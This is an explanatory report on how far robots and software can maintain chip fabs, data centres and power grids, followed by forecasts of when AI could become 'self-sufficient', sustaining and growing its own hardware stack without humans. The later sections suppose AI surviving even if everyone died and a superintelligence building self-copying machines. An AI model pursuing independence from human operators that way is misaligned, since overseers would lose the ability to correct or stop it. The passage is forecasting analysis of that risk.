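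Automatic process control makes small corrections between wafers. Suppose an etching machine should cut 100 nanometres deep, but the last wafer measured 103, and the machine etches 2 nanometres a second. The software could set

new time = old time − w × (measured depth − target depth) / etching rate,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that prevents it from overreacting to one odd measurement. With w = 0.5, it shortens the next etch by 0.75 seconds. This compensates for some of the drift as residue builds up in the chamber, so the machine may run a little longer between cleanings. But no change of settings removes the residue.

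Other software monitors pressure, temperature and gas flow and stops the machine if they leave the normal range. This protects the wafers, but the machine then stays stopped until a technician attends to it.

Predictive maintenance uses the same kind of data to estimate when a part will fail. Suppose a fab's vacuum pumps last at least 10 months and 12 on average, so the fab replaces them every 9 months to be safe. If software could reliably give two weeks' warning, each pump could run for 11.5 months on average, and the fab would need 22% fewer replacements. Real predictions are less reliable, and even with perfect ones a technician would still have to change every pump.

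Equipment suppliers can now diagnose some faults in Samsung's fabs remotely. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Samsung was sharing live data from its fabs with about 60 partners, most of them equipment suppliers. Samsung had previously kept even error codes inside the fab for security reasons, so a supplier had to send a technician to investigate a breakdown, according to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire*. Now nobody has to travel if the fix is a new setting, and even when someone in the fab has to fit a new part, the supplier's expert may not need to travel.

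### Robots that service fab machines

Lam Research introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. It is an arm on a mobile base, with interchangeable tools for cleaning the etching chamber, replacing parts that wear out, and tightening the bolts that seal the chamber. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024) mentions the first two jobs.

Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* reports the vendor's claim that Dextro can install these parts with more than twice the accuracy of a person. The claim doesn't cover how many people the fab needs. A badly seated part can spoil wafers, so a fab might buy the robot for its accuracy even if it saved no labour. A human operator controls Dextro, but Price says the robot can spare a fab from sending a team of technicians into the equipment, so one person may be able to replace several for some jobs.

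Chamber cleaning is probably one of the easier jobs to automate, because it happens regularly, the chamber always has the same shape, and the company that designs the robot also designs the machine. A fault that nobody has seen before has none of these advantages. After cleaning, the fab still has to pump the air out of the chamber, check it for leaks and usually run test wafers before it makes products on the machine. Software can do much of the measuring, but engineers often decide what to do if the results are poor.

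Dextro works on etching machines, so a fab full of Dextro robots would depend just as much on ASML's field service engineers to maintain its lithography machines.

### Will fabs run without staff by 2030?

Samsung has announced more than one plan for its factories, and news reports tend to merge them with what it has already done:

| Statement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Production staff down about 85% on converted packaging lines | Result, claimed by Samsung |
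| Equipment failures down nearly 90% on those lines | Result, claimed by Samsung |
| Suppliers can diagnose faults remotely | In use since June 2026 |
| Robots maintain machines in wafer fabs | Planned from 2028 |
| All Samsung factories are "AI-driven" | Target for 2030 |
| Chip factories run without staff | Target for 2030 |

The two results come from Clubic's article, which also says that overall efficiency more than doubled. They apply only to the packaging lines that Samsung chose to convert first, a fraction of its operations, and not to its wafer fabs. The 85% counts production staff, which may not include the technicians who maintain the robots. The fall in failures would still be important if it held up elsewhere, because fewer breakdowns reduce the need for repairers even if robots can't do the repairs.

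Wafer fabs have less to gain from the same approach because they automated wafer transport long ago, and the work people still do there is mostly what was hardest to automate.

The target for "AI-driven factories" is also loose enough that a factory could meet it and still employ thousands of people. Samsung's announcement in early 2026 covers all its factories, including those that don't make chips. The company promises software for quality control, predictive maintenance, repair and logistics, and says it will gradually introduce humanoid and specialised robots.

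The timetable for unstaffed chip plants looks very tight. If the first maintenance robots arrive in 2028, Samsung will have about two years to extend their work from a few routine jobs to every machine in its fabs. By 2030, the fabs seem much more likely to be partly automated than unstaffed.

Saleem presents the plan as a way to break the union's leverage. Samsung talks only about efficiency and quality, according to Clubic. It has discussed factories without people since 2023, before its first large strike, so the dispute can't have been the original reason for the project, though it may have made it more urgent.

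Clubic says that TSMC, SK Hynix and Intel are also aiming for autonomous fabs by around 2030. In an "autonomous" fab, software might make the decisions while people still do the repairs. TSMC plans to hire 8,000 people in Taiwan in 2026, which suggests that it doesn't expect to do without repair staff soon, though many of the recruits may be engineers who develop new processes.

### Robots in data centres

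A few kinds of robot are already in regular use in data centres, though none of those described here does repairs. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* notes that mechanical loaders have long swapped backup tapes. Robot dogs patrol some sites for security, and Fortune (2026) reports that their maker, Boston Dynamics, told Business Insider that interest from data centres had risen sharply. At several Meta sites, robots move heavy server racks and keep track of equipment.

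Meta is testing robots on repairs. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), based on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, a pair of two-armed robots has practised cabling at a data centre in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Robots at a site in Ohio reseat components, and Meta is also testing a single arm that cuts and restores power to servers. After more than a year, the cabling robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't ready for the dense cabling in NVIDIA's GB300, a recent system for AI.

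The older robots that track equipment have trouble with corners and cables. Their cameras are greyscale, so they can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers have to move some of the robots between buildings by hand.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Staffing might fall by less. If robots reduced the work of 20 server technicians to the equivalent of four full-time jobs, keeping one technician on site at all times would still take about five people.

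Microsoft has published more about how its robots work. Hong and colleagues built one robot that finds a transceiver among the cables, pulls it out and puts it back, and another that separates the transceiver from its cable, inspects both under a camera and cleans them. The whole operation takes a few minutes. If the second robot can't confirm that the parts are clean, it requests human help. The team wasn't working on automating the laying of new fibre, which technicians have to thread through channels above and beside the racks.

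Hong and colleagues also adapted the levels that engineers use for driverless cars:

| Level | Who does the repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians, by hand | Most data centre repairs |
| 1 | Technicians operating a device | Microsoft's cleaning robot used on its own |
| 2 | Robots do particular tasks under supervision or by remote control | Meta's cabling trials |
| 3 | Robots do whole jobs with limited supervision | Microsoft's prototypes work towards this |
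| 4 | Robots do every repair without supervision | Many years away, in Microsoft's view in 2024 |

They expected the later levels to be easier to reach than Level 2. That may be too hopeful, because the last few per cent of repairs are likely to include the rare and awkward ones, where engineers have the fewest examples for training a robot.

Cables cause much of the difficulty. They bend, overlap and hide what is behind them, and moving one can briefly interrupt the data it carries. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues use a three-dimensional model of the scene to plan the robot's movements. A more recent design on Microsoft's *CRAFT* page uses one arm to part the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm inserts the transceiver. Microsoft says another robot has removed and replaced every connector on a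 switch for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, "with high success rate", but it doesn't give the rate. Demonstrating this on one switch is much easier than cabling a hall full of racks.

He, Laufer and colleagues at the chipmaker Analog Devices built a board that imitates a rack switch and taught a robot arm to unplug a fibre cable, clean its end on a pad and plug it back in (*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, 2026). To train it, people controlled the arm by hand for about 100 demonstrations of each stage. In 48 attempts, the best version grasped and reinserted the connector 76% of the time, compared with 36% for a version that used a single camera.

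With only 48 attempts, the true rate could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. The test was also as easy as the board allows, since all the other ports were empty. The researchers chose this setting partly because their two-fingered gripper couldn't work neatly among tightly packed cables like those in a real rack.

A data centre whose robots could fix 76% of hardware failures would still depend on technicians. At the failure rates IBM reported, a cluster of 4,000 servers would have between 80 and 200 hardware failures a month, leaving technicians with between 19 and 48 repairs. If robots could fix 99%, technicians would have only one or two. A small crew might then look after several sites, provided the owner could wait for them to arrive.

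Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that data centres had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". She has a product to sell in the same market, but the published results support her claim.

Humanoid robots are even less proven. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* reports that the American company Hyperscale Data planned to deploy and train 30 humanoids at its 30-megawatt site in Michigan, and to buy 143 in total for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. At Virginia's staffing rate, a data centre of that size would employ only about 48 people. The company also has the right to resell the robots, so most of them are probably there to gather training data or to be sold.

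Hong and colleagues think the human form is a poor choice for maintenance robots because human technicians struggle to get their fingers between the cables or lift heavy equipment out of the top of a rack. Microsoft's team prefers many small robots, each built for a few tasks.

Liquid cooling creates new work that robots might take over. At a trade show in October 2025, the Taiwanese firm Auras Technology showed robots that refill coolant without human help. TechRadar's *Robots that can automatically refill liquid cooling systems unveiled at OCP Summit* reports that analysts doubt the robots would be cost-effective for most operators. Refilling coolant is also a much simpler job than finding a leak or replacing a pump.

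### Changing the hardware instead of the robot

Large data centres use tens of different transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the switch follows a standard, but the end a person grips varies in shape, stiffness and material. A robot's designers have to plan for each of these differences, which people hardly notice. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest redesigning the hardware to reduce the variety.

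A redesign can also remove the need for a repair, so that it no longer matters whether a robot can do it. Molex (2026) announced a connector that joins up to 192 optical fibres at once and widens the light beam so that dust blocks less of it. Molex claims that this greatly reduces cleaning and inspection and cuts deployment time by up to 85%. Installers can slide equipment into place without lining up each fibre, which should also suit robots, although the connector isn't specifically for them.

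Owners replace AI servers every few years, so designs made for robotic maintenance could spread through data centres fairly quickly. Power equipment and lithography machines stay in use for decades, so robots would have to work on equipment that wasn't designed for them.

At Level 4, an owner could pack equipment more tightly because nobody would need to walk between the racks. That would save space and energy, but it would make the site harder for people to repair if the robots failed. The owner would then have to keep enough robots working or build access for technicians.

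Robots may also make more preventive maintenance worthwhile. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems* (2023) cites an estimate that regular preventive maintenance can avoid 30% to 40% of system timeouts caused by hardware failures. Microsoft does little of it, partly because of the cost and partly because technicians can disturb working equipment when they reach past it. A robot that moves fewer cables than a technician does could do this work at quiet times. It would prevent faults that nobody currently tries to prevent, but might not replace the people who fix the rest.

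### Power plants and grids

Electricity networks have automated their fastest responses for decades because people cannot react in time. Relays trip circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a short circuit. On overhead lines, the breaker usually closes again soon after, because many faults, such as a lightning strike or a branch brushing the wire, clear by themselves. If the fault remains, the breaker opens again and a crew has to find the damage.

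On many local networks, automatic switches can also isolate the damaged section. Suppose a line has four sections with 500 customers each, and a tree brings down the wires in one of them. If the other three can draw power from either end, the switches can restore 1,500 customers within minutes. The other 500 have to wait for line workers.

More recently, utilities have begun to inspect power lines using drones with ordinary and thermal cameras, which look for cracked insulators, hot joints and trees too close to the wires. This work used to require helicopters, climbing or long walks. Some drones take off from a docking station and follow a set route without a pilot on site. Wheeled and four-legged robots read gauges and take thermal images in some substations, and crawling robots can travel along a live high-voltage line. Software helps sort the images. These methods find damage earlier,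 so in the first years they can create more repair work than they save.

Most high-voltage substations have no permanent staff, because operators can open and close the breakers from a distant control room. Wind farms, solar farms and many small hydroelectric stations also run remotely, as do some gas plants that start only when demand is high. If 20 small stations each had one operator on duty around the clock, they would need about 96 operators, at 4.8 per post. A control centre running all 20 with three operators on duty would need about 14. Travelling crews would still maintain the stations.

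Large power plants keep more people on site, and American reactors must have licensed operators on shift however good the controls are. Robots enter parts of nuclear plants that are too radioactive or cramped for people, mainly to inspect and clean them.

Robots for live-line work, in which crews repair a line without switching off the power, come closest to doing line workers' manual work. Chinese utilities use robots on raised platforms to connect branch wires to live local lines. Crews in North America use remotely controlled arms on trucks to hold live wires out of the way while they replace a pole or an insulator. The main gain is safety, because a crew still has to drive the truck, set up the robot and supervise it. Repairs after a storm that breaks poles and blocks roads are also much less predictable than a planned connection.

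Repair of large transformers has changed less. Sensors that monitor the gases dissolved in a transformer's oil can often detect a fault long before it becomes serious, but a transformer with damaged windings still has to go to a workshop for repair.

### Getting parts to the site

Automated transport works best inside one building. A fab's ceiling vehicles run on fixed rails between standard loading platforms, and a warehouse robot usually works on a smooth floor. A spare part from another country passes through loading docks, roads, airports and customs, with people involved at nearly every stage.

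Parts of this journey are becoming more automated. Many warehouses already use robots to store and fetch goods, and a few companies run driverless lorries on fixed motorway routes. But someone usually has to load the lorry, secure the cargo and deal with any problems. The Meta trials showed that even moving a robot to the next building can require a person.

The quantity of parts may not be the main difficulty. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study of data centres in space, allows for 2.9 to 4.0 tonnes of replacement hardware a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site on Earth would need 8 to 11 tonnes a day, or about half a lorryload. The comparison is rough because space hardware differs from hardware on the ground, but it suggests that an owner could depend less on daily deliveries by storing common parts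 on site.

Stocks help less with very large or unusual items. An EUV machine travels in dozens of containers on several cargo planes, and ASML's engineers must reassemble it. Moving a transformer of several hundred tonnes takes a special trailer or railway wagon, a crew, permits and sometimes stronger bridges. These journeys are rare and all somewhat different, so there is little reason to build robots for them.

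### Expert help for less skilled hands

Owners can also make each expert's time go further without robots, by having the expert guide someone else remotely. During the pandemic, when engineers couldn't travel, equipment makers including ASML used headsets with cameras so that specialists at home could see what an engineer in the fab saw and talk them through the job. Because they don't have to travel, one specialist can help several sites in a day.

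AI assistants may extend this by searching manuals and old repair records, suggesting likely causes and checking a photograph of the finished job. They would make written knowledge, such as the procedures in TSMC's internal register, far easier to use during a repair. They are less useful for knowledge nobody has written down, such as how a worn seal feels or how hard to pull on a stuck connector.

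Some devices still need a person to do the manual work but supply the expertise themselves, so many more people could do the job. When a technician uses Microsoft's cleaning robot as a standalone tool, the technician brings the cable and the robot checks whether it is clean. It inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. Molex says that combining its new connector with a detachable one from its partner Teramount reduces the need for optical expertise on site.

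These examples show that guidance can shorten one task, but not whether a beginner with an assistant can do a specialist's whole job. A convincing trial would randomly assign technicians with little experience to repair real faults with or without the assistant, then compare them with specialists on time, errors and repeat failures, since a beginner might get a machine running again without fixing the cause. Evidence from office work is a poor substitute. AI assistants have often helped the least experienced customer support staff most, but a repair mistake such as scratching a mirror in a lithography machine does more damage than a bad answer to a customer.

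If such trials went well, an owner could replace striking specialists with newcomers working under guidance in weeks rather than months, even if robots improved no further.

### Who maintains the robots?

Robots add machines that somebody has to charge, clean, calibrate and repair. Whether they save labour overall depends on how much attention they need. Suppose robots take over a share a of the manual work, need s hours for what a technician does in one, and require u hours of human supervision and upkeep for each hour they run. For every hour people used to work, they now work

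(1 − a) + a × s × u

hours. In the next table, robots take over 80% of the work and need twice as long as people.

| Human attention per robot hour | Hours people work for every 100 before |
|---|---|
| 1 hour (constant supervision) | 180 |
| 12 minutes (one person for five robots) | 52 |
| 3 minutes (occasional upkeep) | 28 |

Slow robots under constant supervision need more labour than they replace, and the published trials look most like this case. A robot saves labour only if supervising it takes less of a person's time than doing the job by hand (s × u < 1). Faster robots would help, but letting one person supervise several robots could help even more. A company may still run a trial that uses more labour than it saves, to collect data and improve the robots.

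Hong and colleagues say they want to make sure that today's data centre technicians don't become "the technicians of robots in the future". Their small robots share common parts, which should make repairs easier and let the owner stock fewer spares.

Robots could also repair each other. The orbital data centre study develops this idea furthest, because sending a technician into space would be expensive. Its plan for a one-megawatt data centre allows for 323 to 349 standard maintenance operations a year, nearly one a day. Specialised machines and supervised or remotely controlled robots would do most of them, and larger visiting robots would recover broken equipment and replace the local robots. The study lists "robots that can recover other robots" among the technologies that still need development. At one gigawatt, its plan still includes depots, repair facilities and technical staff.

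When a spare replaces a broken robot, somebody still has to repair the broken one or build another, and that takes motors, gears, sensors and chips from a supply chain of its own. How fast that supply chain could grow is a separate question from whether the robots work.

A fleet of robots can also fail all at once. A bad software update could disable every robot of the same model, and a network or power failure might stop the robots when the site needs them. An owner who has laid off its technicians would then depend on the robot maker's engineers, much as chipmakers depend on ASML's.

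### Which steps still need people

In the table below, "routine" means that machines normally do the step without a person. "Trial" covers prototypes, tests and early products under human control. "People" means that humans still do most of the work, whether manual or mental, even if software helps. The entries for power networks describe usual practice at large utilities, and smaller ones may be less automated.

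| Step | Fabs | Data centres | Power networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Routine | Routine | Routine for short circuits; drones and sensors find much of the slower damage |
| Diagnose | Routine for familiar faults; people for the rest | Routine for simple faults; people often find the cause by trying repairs | Routine for locating many line faults; people for most equipment |
| Bring the part | Routine for wafers; people for spare parts | Routine for racks at some Meta sites; people for most spare parts | People |
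| Open and replace | Trial for some etching machines; people for the rest | Trial for cables, transceivers and some components; people for the rest | Trial or limited use on live lines; people for the rest |
| Recalibrate | Routine for small corrections; people after most repairs | Routine for software settings; people for physical adjustments | Routine for some remote settings; people after most repairs |
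| Verify | Routine for many measurements; people judge unusual results | Routine for connection tests; trial for inspecting fibres | Routine for remote readings; people test repaired equipment |

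## Forecasts of when machines could maintain the whole stack

People still do most physical repair work, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long that will last. The boldest forecasts concern self-sufficient AI. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) defines this as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The population includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

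At first, the AI could run more copies of itself on the same chips by making its software more efficient. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out. The machines would then have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build data centres and power plants, while repairing everything they already had.

Her definition depends on deployment as well as capability. Planned Obsolescence gives the example of an AI that could run power plants through robots while people still do the job. If everyone died, the AI would be capable of running the plants but might not have enough robots in place. It would need to deploy more before the grid failed and its data centres ran out of generator fuel. Many data centres keep enough for one to three days.

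Cotra doesn't expect such a gap to last. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by a couple of years at most. In her view, the industry is open to new technology and lightly regulated, and AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. Her point about light regulation applies better to chipmaking and data centres than to electricity, because of the American rules on certified and licensed operators.

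### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Planned Obsolescence sets out three thresholds that a sector would cross on the way to full automation. Y is the sector's output with both people and AI, Y_A is its output with AI alone, and Y_H is its output with people alone.

| Threshold | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone produce something, however little | Y_A > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AI costs more than losing the people | Y_A > Y_H |
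| Supremacy | Removing the people raises output | Y_A > Y |

Parity compares people to AI, not to machines in general. If Y_H meant people with no machines, it would be zero for a fab, because nobody can make a modern chip without a lithography machine. The fab would then reach parity as soon as it reached adequacy. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* uses a clearer version, comparing firing all the people to going back to the AI of 2020.

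Machines have reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only slows down a good program. Adequacy is harder to spot, because nobody would hand a sector over to machines that could barely run it. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may already have reached it.

Adequacy in AI production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency, which also requires the machines to replace themselves as fast as they wear out. For example, an AI population with 1 million processors that last six years would need about 167,000 new ones a year to keep the number steady. Suppose its fabs make 500,000 a year with people's help. If output fell by 60% without people, the fabs would still make 200,000 and the population could grow. If it fell by 75%, they would make 125,000 and the population would shrink. The same condition applies to robots, fab machines and power plants, and a shortfall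 in one would eventually reduce the output of the others.

A Redwood Research post gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The post's own forecasts are later, at early 2031 for research and late 2034 for a broader milestone that includes winning wars. Cotra's gap between the two milestones is short because she expects automated research to produce AI that learns physical skills from very little data. The remaining work would then mostly be deploying AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to operate.

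### Ten years or fifty

In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. That is about four years later than her median for production parity, but parity should come close to implying self-sufficiency, so neither date is very firm. The gap between her forecast and Lee's is much larger. He gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and put his median at 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

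Lee's main reason is that physical technology keeps taking longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had reported on Starship's pavement delivery robots. They seemed ready to spread everywhere and needed no hardware breakthrough, but they still aren't common. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back. He would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones.

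Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical work at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might avoid the need for humanoid robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. Trends in robotics are weak evidence about this route, so someone who takes it seriously could still forecast a short timeline even if robots fall short of expectations.

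Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, and Lee agreed. Nobody has counted them, and the closest counts are far smaller: a little over 300,000 people at eight large chip and equipment companies, perhaps 50,000 permanent staff in the world's large data centres, and about 1.3 million people who would be needed to supply all the world's electricity at American staffing levels. If the guess is right, most of the tens of millions must be builders, miners, transport workers and employees of suppliers, many of whom spend only part of their time on anything that AI uses. The total also depends on whether it includes the farmers and doctors who keep those workers alive, since machines would not need them.

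### Hands and repairs

Lee's first doubt about humanoid robots concerns their hands. Human hands have many touch sensors and can hold a fragile object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, mentioned a stronger version of this argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks engineers don't even have the sensors to collect the right training data on touch. Others reply that robots could use different sensors instead, as driverless cars add radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to their cameras.

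Cotra leans towards seeing software as the bigger problem. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without new hands. The connector trial at Analog Devices offers some support for both views, since the robot did much better with more cameras but its gripper was still too clumsy for tightly packed cables.

Lee concedes that robots may not need good hands, because owners could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Redesigning servers would be much quicker than redesigning lithography machines.

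Lee's argument about durability is harder to answer. A prototype robot that costs $1 million might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas people can work for decades and their cuts heal. Cotra asked whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would justify extrapolating to the number of robots that AI needs. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said this wouldn't help if a robot's elbow motor wore out every week.

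Some manufacturers now advertise easier repairs. UDN reports that UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, claims its new Walker S3 can work for up to eight hours at a stretch and swap batteries in 30 seconds. Its arms detach quickly, and the company says repairs take 76% less time. A robot that broke down after every 40 hours of work and took 10 hours to repair would be available 80% of the time. Cutting the repair to 2.4 hours would raise that to 94%. Another robot might also be able to change a quick-release arm. But faster repairs wouldn't make breakdowns less frequent, and somebody would still have to make or mend the arms.

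AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, has built more than 20,000, but it told Global Times that long-term maintenance was an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype.

### Whether AI could acquire tacit knowledge

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. An AI that inherited the fabs might be in the same position.

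Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that a more general AI could read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

The training would have to happen while the experts were still around. Some of it is possible now, since engineers can film repairs and guide a robot arm through them. Rare faults are a bigger problem. If a fault occurs once every five years in a fab, 20 similar fabs would provide only four examples a year, and the companies that own them might not share the data. Workers may also be reluctant to teach a system that could weaken their position.

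Trial and error works best when testing is quick and cheap. Redwood Research estimated in spring 2026 that AI could complete software tasks about 20 times longer than those in a standard test suite if results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. The AI can run its own tests, fix what fails and try again, so individual mistakes matter less. The AI's judgement was improving much more slowly.

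A fab gives feedback far more slowly than a computer program. If each attempt at fixing a process took five months to produce finished wafers, six attempts in a row would take two and a half years, however fast the AI could think. The AI could shorten this by trying many settings at once and measuring wafers during production. But a bad attempt at repairing a mirror in an EUV machine could destroy the mirror.

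This kind of work has taken people years, both in ASML's programme for its old PAS 5500 machines and in the Shenzhen laboratory's EUV project. An AI might be faster, but nobody seems to have tested one on a fab specialist's whole job.

### Scattered jobs and the last 1%

Many jobs in the stack are done in awkward places. Lee mentions miners, loggers, and technicians who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect fibres. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be at that mine for the remaining 1%. He therefore thinks even a heavily automated AI economy would need far more than a few thousand people. He guessed tens of millions, though he later said he didn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

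Even a small remainder of human work can require many people. If 100,000 mines, substations, warehouses and other sites each needed one person on duty around the clock, and each post took 4.8 people to cover, they would employ 480,000 people, even if most of them spent their shifts waiting. Some sites could share a travelling crew, but only if repairs could wait until it arrived.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the harder physical jobs at about the same time, from very broad training. Language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation this way, whereas programmers had automated arithmetic and chess separately. If robots follow the same pattern, the odd jobs at 100,000 sites wouldn't each need a separate invention. Two robots at each site would cost $4 billion in total, at $20,000 per robot.

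That price may not be far off. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Such a robot may still be too unreliable to leave alone in a mine, so the forecast is more relevant to cost than to Lee's main objection.

He also questions whether companies would bother to automate the last 1%. Replacing a fab's workers would save their wages, but he doubts it would make the fab run much faster. Most routine tasks there are probably automated already, and the staff stay because machines sometimes need fixing. If a rare repair takes 200 hours a year at $100 an hour, it costs $20,000 a year. A $5 million robot built for that repair would take 250 years to pay for itself at one site, but only six months if it could serve 500 similar sites. Owners would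 automate common repairs and leave the unusual ones to people.

Cotra and Collier think the incentive to automate fabs comes from expansion. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and new fabs in the United States struggle to find trained staff. TSMC's revenue per employee is so far above its wages that if automation let a fab open a year earlier, the extra revenue could be worth much more than the wages saved. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects that Arizona lacks expertise, which robots wouldn't supply unless AI had learned it.

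Profit gives companies less reason to replace their last few workers. A company that had automated 99% of the work could expand almost as fast with a few people as with none. It might still replace those people with general-purpose robots, because it would already have bought the robots for other work.

### How fast robot production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines how many robots the world could make if they became useful for most manual work. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025, with production doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend much, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

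For comparison, they looked at surges in demand for other complicated products. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production went from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. They then assumed that a surge in demand for robots arrives at the end of 2027, when the world makes 200,000 humanoids a year and output doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. The surge would raise that growth to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold a year, and three years later output would be roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

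They also checked whether factories and parts could keep up. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would be a large but manageable task, requiring about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

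Precision gears called reducers are the tightest limit. They turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million a year of the planetary type, and each humanoid in the study uses six, so the cap is

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

At 2 million a year and four per robot, a second type of reducer also limits production to 500,000 robots a year. Other industries buy reducers too, so the real limit is lower. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, so meeting Lee's demand for better hands is partly a manufacturing problem. However, making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or a chip factory's precision, and their makers already plan to expand.

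With these limits included, Denain and Rivière's estimates come out lower than the historical comparisons suggest:

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if gear production expands quickly and factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Would take unusually good luck, and probably simple hands |

All three rows assume that capable robots exist, so the study can't show when they will. It also assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion and mostly leaves out robots that build other robots. Including them would speed up growth after the first few waves of production.

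Production of humanoid robots in 2026 has stayed fairly close to the old trend of doubling every six months. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese-language report on figures from the market-research firm Counterpoint, puts shipments at over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, compared with 64,000 on the old trend.

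Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and over 22,000, while a Chinese industry group claims that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. The sources agree that most humanoids come from China, including TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which covers the same six months. Chip companies elsewhere would therefore depend on Chinese robot makers, at least at first.

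### Replacing ten million workers

How much would 1.5 to 3 million robots a year achieve? Suppose that the AI production stack needs ten million people, each working 1,800 hours a year. If a robot works h hours a year at s times a person's speed, the number of robots needed is

N = 10,000,000 × 1,800 / (h × s),

and if each lasts T years, keeping the fleet at that size takes N / T new robots a year. The three kinds of robot below are invented.

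| Robot | Hours a year | Speed compared with a person | Lifetime | Robots needed | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | 5,400 | Same | 3 years | 3.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Middling | 3,600 | Half | 2 years | 10 million | 5 million |
| Fragile | 1,800 | Half | 6 months | 20 million | 40 million |

At Denain and Rivière's "clearly achievable" rate, factories could build the whole fleet in one to two years if the robots were durable, and then maintain it easily. With robots of middling durability, even 3 million a year would not be enough. The fleet would stop growing at 6 million, 60% of what the stack needs, because old robots would wear out as fast as new ones arrived. With fragile robots, it would stop at 1.5 million, less than a tenth of the requirement.

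Factory output is therefore a serious obstacle only if robots are slow or short-lived. For comparison, producing 54,000 durable robots a year, roughly the 2026 rate, would eventually replace about 490,000 workers, or 5% of the ten million.

These figures favour Cotra in some ways. They count every robot as working in AI production, although farms, shops and armies would want robots too. They leave out the work of maintaining the robots, and they treat an hour's work at a Chilean mine as interchangeable with one at a Taiwanese fab. If the stack needs 30 million people, all the robot numbers triple. But the figures also leave out robots that build robots, and specialised machines that might do much of the work more cheaply than humanoids.

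Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years for mass production is consistent with the study. At 10 million robots a year, making the 100 million at the bottom of his range would take ten years, even if none wore out. He is thinking of enough robots to replace people across the economy, whereas a stack that needs ten million workers could run with far fewer robots. The disagreement over robot numbers is therefore partly about how much of the economy AI would need.

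### What would favour each forecaster

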